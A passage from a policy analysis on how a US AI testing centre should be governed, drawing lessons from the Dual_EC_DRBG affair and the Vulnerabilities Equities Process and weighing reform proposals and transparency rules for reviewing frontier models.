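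Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this weakness in 2007 but could not show that anyone knew d. In September 2013, newspapers citing Snowden's documents reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and later removed it. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it built in a back door.

Outside experts who reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted procedures that committed it to greater openness about how it develops standards. It also invited scientists around the world to propose new encryption methods and attack one another's proposals.

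NIST kept working with the NSA. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a presidential order issued in June, still has the Commerce Secretary act through NIST and consult the NSA on the move to newer encryption. NIST recovered by making its work easier to check and by building enough expertise to disagree with the NSA. CAISSI, with around 30 staff, would struggle to build that expertise.

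Executive Order 14409 creates a similar dependence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The order's wording leaves some doubt about who decides which models meet the standard, but the director defines the threshold and his agency helps build the test. If the test contains a mistake, nobody outside the process can find it. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the standard.

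The comparison is limited because a test isn't part of the product, so a bad AI benchmark wouldn't let the NSA read customers' conversations. The greater danger is that the threshold is too high or too low and nobody notices. People abroad would be suspicious of even a good benchmark because of what happened in 2013.

### Software flaws that the government keeps

When an American agency finds a software vulnerability that nobody else seems to know about, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. It published the rules in 2017, after years of running the process largely in secret. Ten departments and agencies take part, including Commerce and the CIA, and the NSA administers it.

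The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation. The other agencies have five working days to object and another seven to seek agreement. If they can't agree, a board decides. The members weigh the flaw's value for intelligence against the damage that criminals or foreign states could do with it, and at least once a year they review each decision to keep a flaw secret.

The NSA's handling of one Microsoft Windows flaw turned out badly. The agency reportedly used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. The WannaCry attack used it in May and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, many of which hadn't installed the fix.

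Outsiders can't judge how often the process gets the balance right. A government report that became public in 2025 gives the number of flaws agencies disclosed in 2023, which was 39, but not the number they kept secret.

This case is the closest to AI testing because models now find such flaws themselves. A tester who ran an unreleased model on widely used programs for a week might find hundreds. A process that allows 12 working days before a disputed flaw reaches the board couldn't handle that many each week.

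Ownership also differs, because a developer lends the government its model so that testers can make it safer, while the flaws are usually in another company's software. If the NSA kept those flaws secret, the developer would have helped leave other companies' customers exposed. It is also unclear whether the process covers jailbreaks, which are flaws in the model's own behaviour.

A testing agreement could settle much of this with one rule requiring testers to report every flaw they find with a borrowed model to the maker of the flawed software. The NSA would lose some useful discoveries, but it could still look for flaws with models it has bought, under the ordinary process.

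### Five remedies

Reformers disagree about where a testing body should be and who should check its work. Each proposal would reassure some groups more than others.

| Remedy | Whom it reassures most | Who may still object |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian body with security links | Companies | Security agencies, which fear leaks |
| Leadership by security agencies | Security agencies | The public and other countries |
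| Independent agency | The public | Companies, if it can restrict their products |
| Outside assessors from research centres | Companies that doubt the NSA's benchmark | The public, because the results stay secret |
| Privately endowed institute | The public and other countries | Security agencies, which gain nothing from it in an emergency |

Supporters of the present American design, a civilian body with security links, want to strengthen it. In April 2026, a group of House members argued that NIST had been a trusted and impartial leader in technical standards for over a century. Hyperdimensional's early 2025 essay *On the US AI Safety Institute* favours a civilian body because it can understand catastrophic risks without having regulatory powers to abuse. Such a body could also develop tests for ordinary buyers, such as a hospital choosing software to update patient records.

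This arrangement's weakness became clear in 2026, when the centre lost a director, an announcement and its publications without any change in the law. The essay also describes an earlier scare in January 2025, when the new administration suggested that agencies consider dismissing recently hired staff, which at the institute meant nearly everyone. A bill in the House would write the centre's role into law, but companies and other agencies could still ignore the centre's advice.

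Those who want security agencies to lead argue that hacking is among the most dangerous things models can do, and that these agencies know the attackers and can keep the tests away from them. An intelligence agency can also work openly with companies, as GCHQ does in Britain through the National Cyber Security Centre. GCHQ has published its process for deciding which security flaws to disclose, and an independent commissioner oversees that process.

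The American record is less reassuring. The Pentagon office that tests new weapons independently of their developers had removed its public reports from its website by August 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. This is a serious argument that also applies to reports on AI models. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, so outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy protects soldiers or conceals poor testing.

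Not all the security agencies are well staffed, either. CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump returned to office, as Greig reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). So in practice, if security agencies led, the NSA would probably be in charge. Companies might also delay sharing a model if they thought the NSA would declare it dangerous and hold up its release.

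**An independent agency.** Rasser accepts that the testing centre is too exposed to politics today, and considers this the best reason to protect it by law. He proposes:

- fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, so that no president can replace them all at once
- money from Congress instead of fees from the companies it reviews
- mandatory unclassified findings
- rules on conflicts of interest, with a waiting period before staff can join a company they have assessed
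- several competing outside evaluators
- audits by the Government Accountability Office and an expiry date, after which Congress must renew the agency

Some critics expect companies to capture such an agency, but he replies that companies can already influence decisions in private, as Amazon did in June.

Rasser cites a proposed budget of $100 million a year, ten times what the centre gets now. Legal protection is also weaker than it looks. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the NRC, years before his fixed term ended. Congress had also required the Pentagon's testing office to publish its annual reports online. A duty to publish therefore needs an enforcer, such as a court that can hear a complaint from Congress or the public.

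The Federation of American Scientists proposes leaving the final decision to the security agencies but having outside experts check the evaluation standards. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

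The Federation concedes that another step would take time and money. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres, so their staff might also hesitate to tell an important client that its test is bad. It would help if some of the centres reported to another department, or if Congress received every assessment in full.

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes a privately endowed institute based away from political capitals, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of around $12 million a year. He argues that government bodies are politically fragile, universities can close unpopular centres, and industry-funded bodies avoid conclusions that divide their members. Donors could never take back the endowment, which would need to be about $300 million if the institute spent 4% of it each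 year.

The scholars would study whether safety rules change companies' behaviour, and would establish the facts after an incident. They wouldn't test models or need access to companies' secrets. The institute could therefore criticise a testing body but not replace one, and it would be of little use at the start of an emergency. Its independence would also depend on who chose the first trustees.

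### Rules that one body could adopt

A testing body can borrow from several of these proposals without waiting for Congress to create a new agency. It could start by publishing a short summary for every model it reviews, by default within 60 days of the model's release. An official who wanted to delay a summary would have to sign a dated order and give the reasons to auditors with security clearances. The body would publish the number of delays each year, even when the reasons were secret.

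If the body had to report how many review summaries officials delayed, legislators could notice a change, such as a rise from five of 20 summaries one year to 18 the next, without learning any secrets. Under such a rule, the June 2026 halt would have appeared in an official record, and senators wouldn't have had to rely on a newspaper's unnamed sources. A summary can omit the method that got past a safeguard and still record that the testers found one, told the developer and checked the repair.

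To keep companies' trust, the agreement should list the purposes for which the government may use a model and require a record of everyone who has had access to it. Those purposes should exclude developing weapons and punishing a company for its political opinions. Making testers wait a year before joining a rival would reduce the risk to trade secrets but make recruitment harder. A body that pays much less than the industry could offer testers part of their salary during that year. Paying half of a $195,200 salary, IFP's figure for a technical role, would cost about $98,000 for each person who leaves.

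Security agencies need to know that the body's openness has limits. The body could restrict intelligence to a small group of staff with security clearances and let the other evaluators work only on models and unclassified tests. Foreign governments would find its comparisons of American and Chinese models more credible if it ran the same tests on both, let an allied country's testing body repeat some of them, and published unflattering results about both.

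These rules wouldn't remove every suspicion, because an auditor with a security clearance can be too friendly and an administration that dislikes the rules may ignore them. The rules would also slow the body down, so in an emergency it should be able to warn people first and complete the records within days. If the body can't keep its reviews of companies' models separate from the search for new cyber weapons, another organization should do the search, because developers are unlikely to keep lending their models for both.
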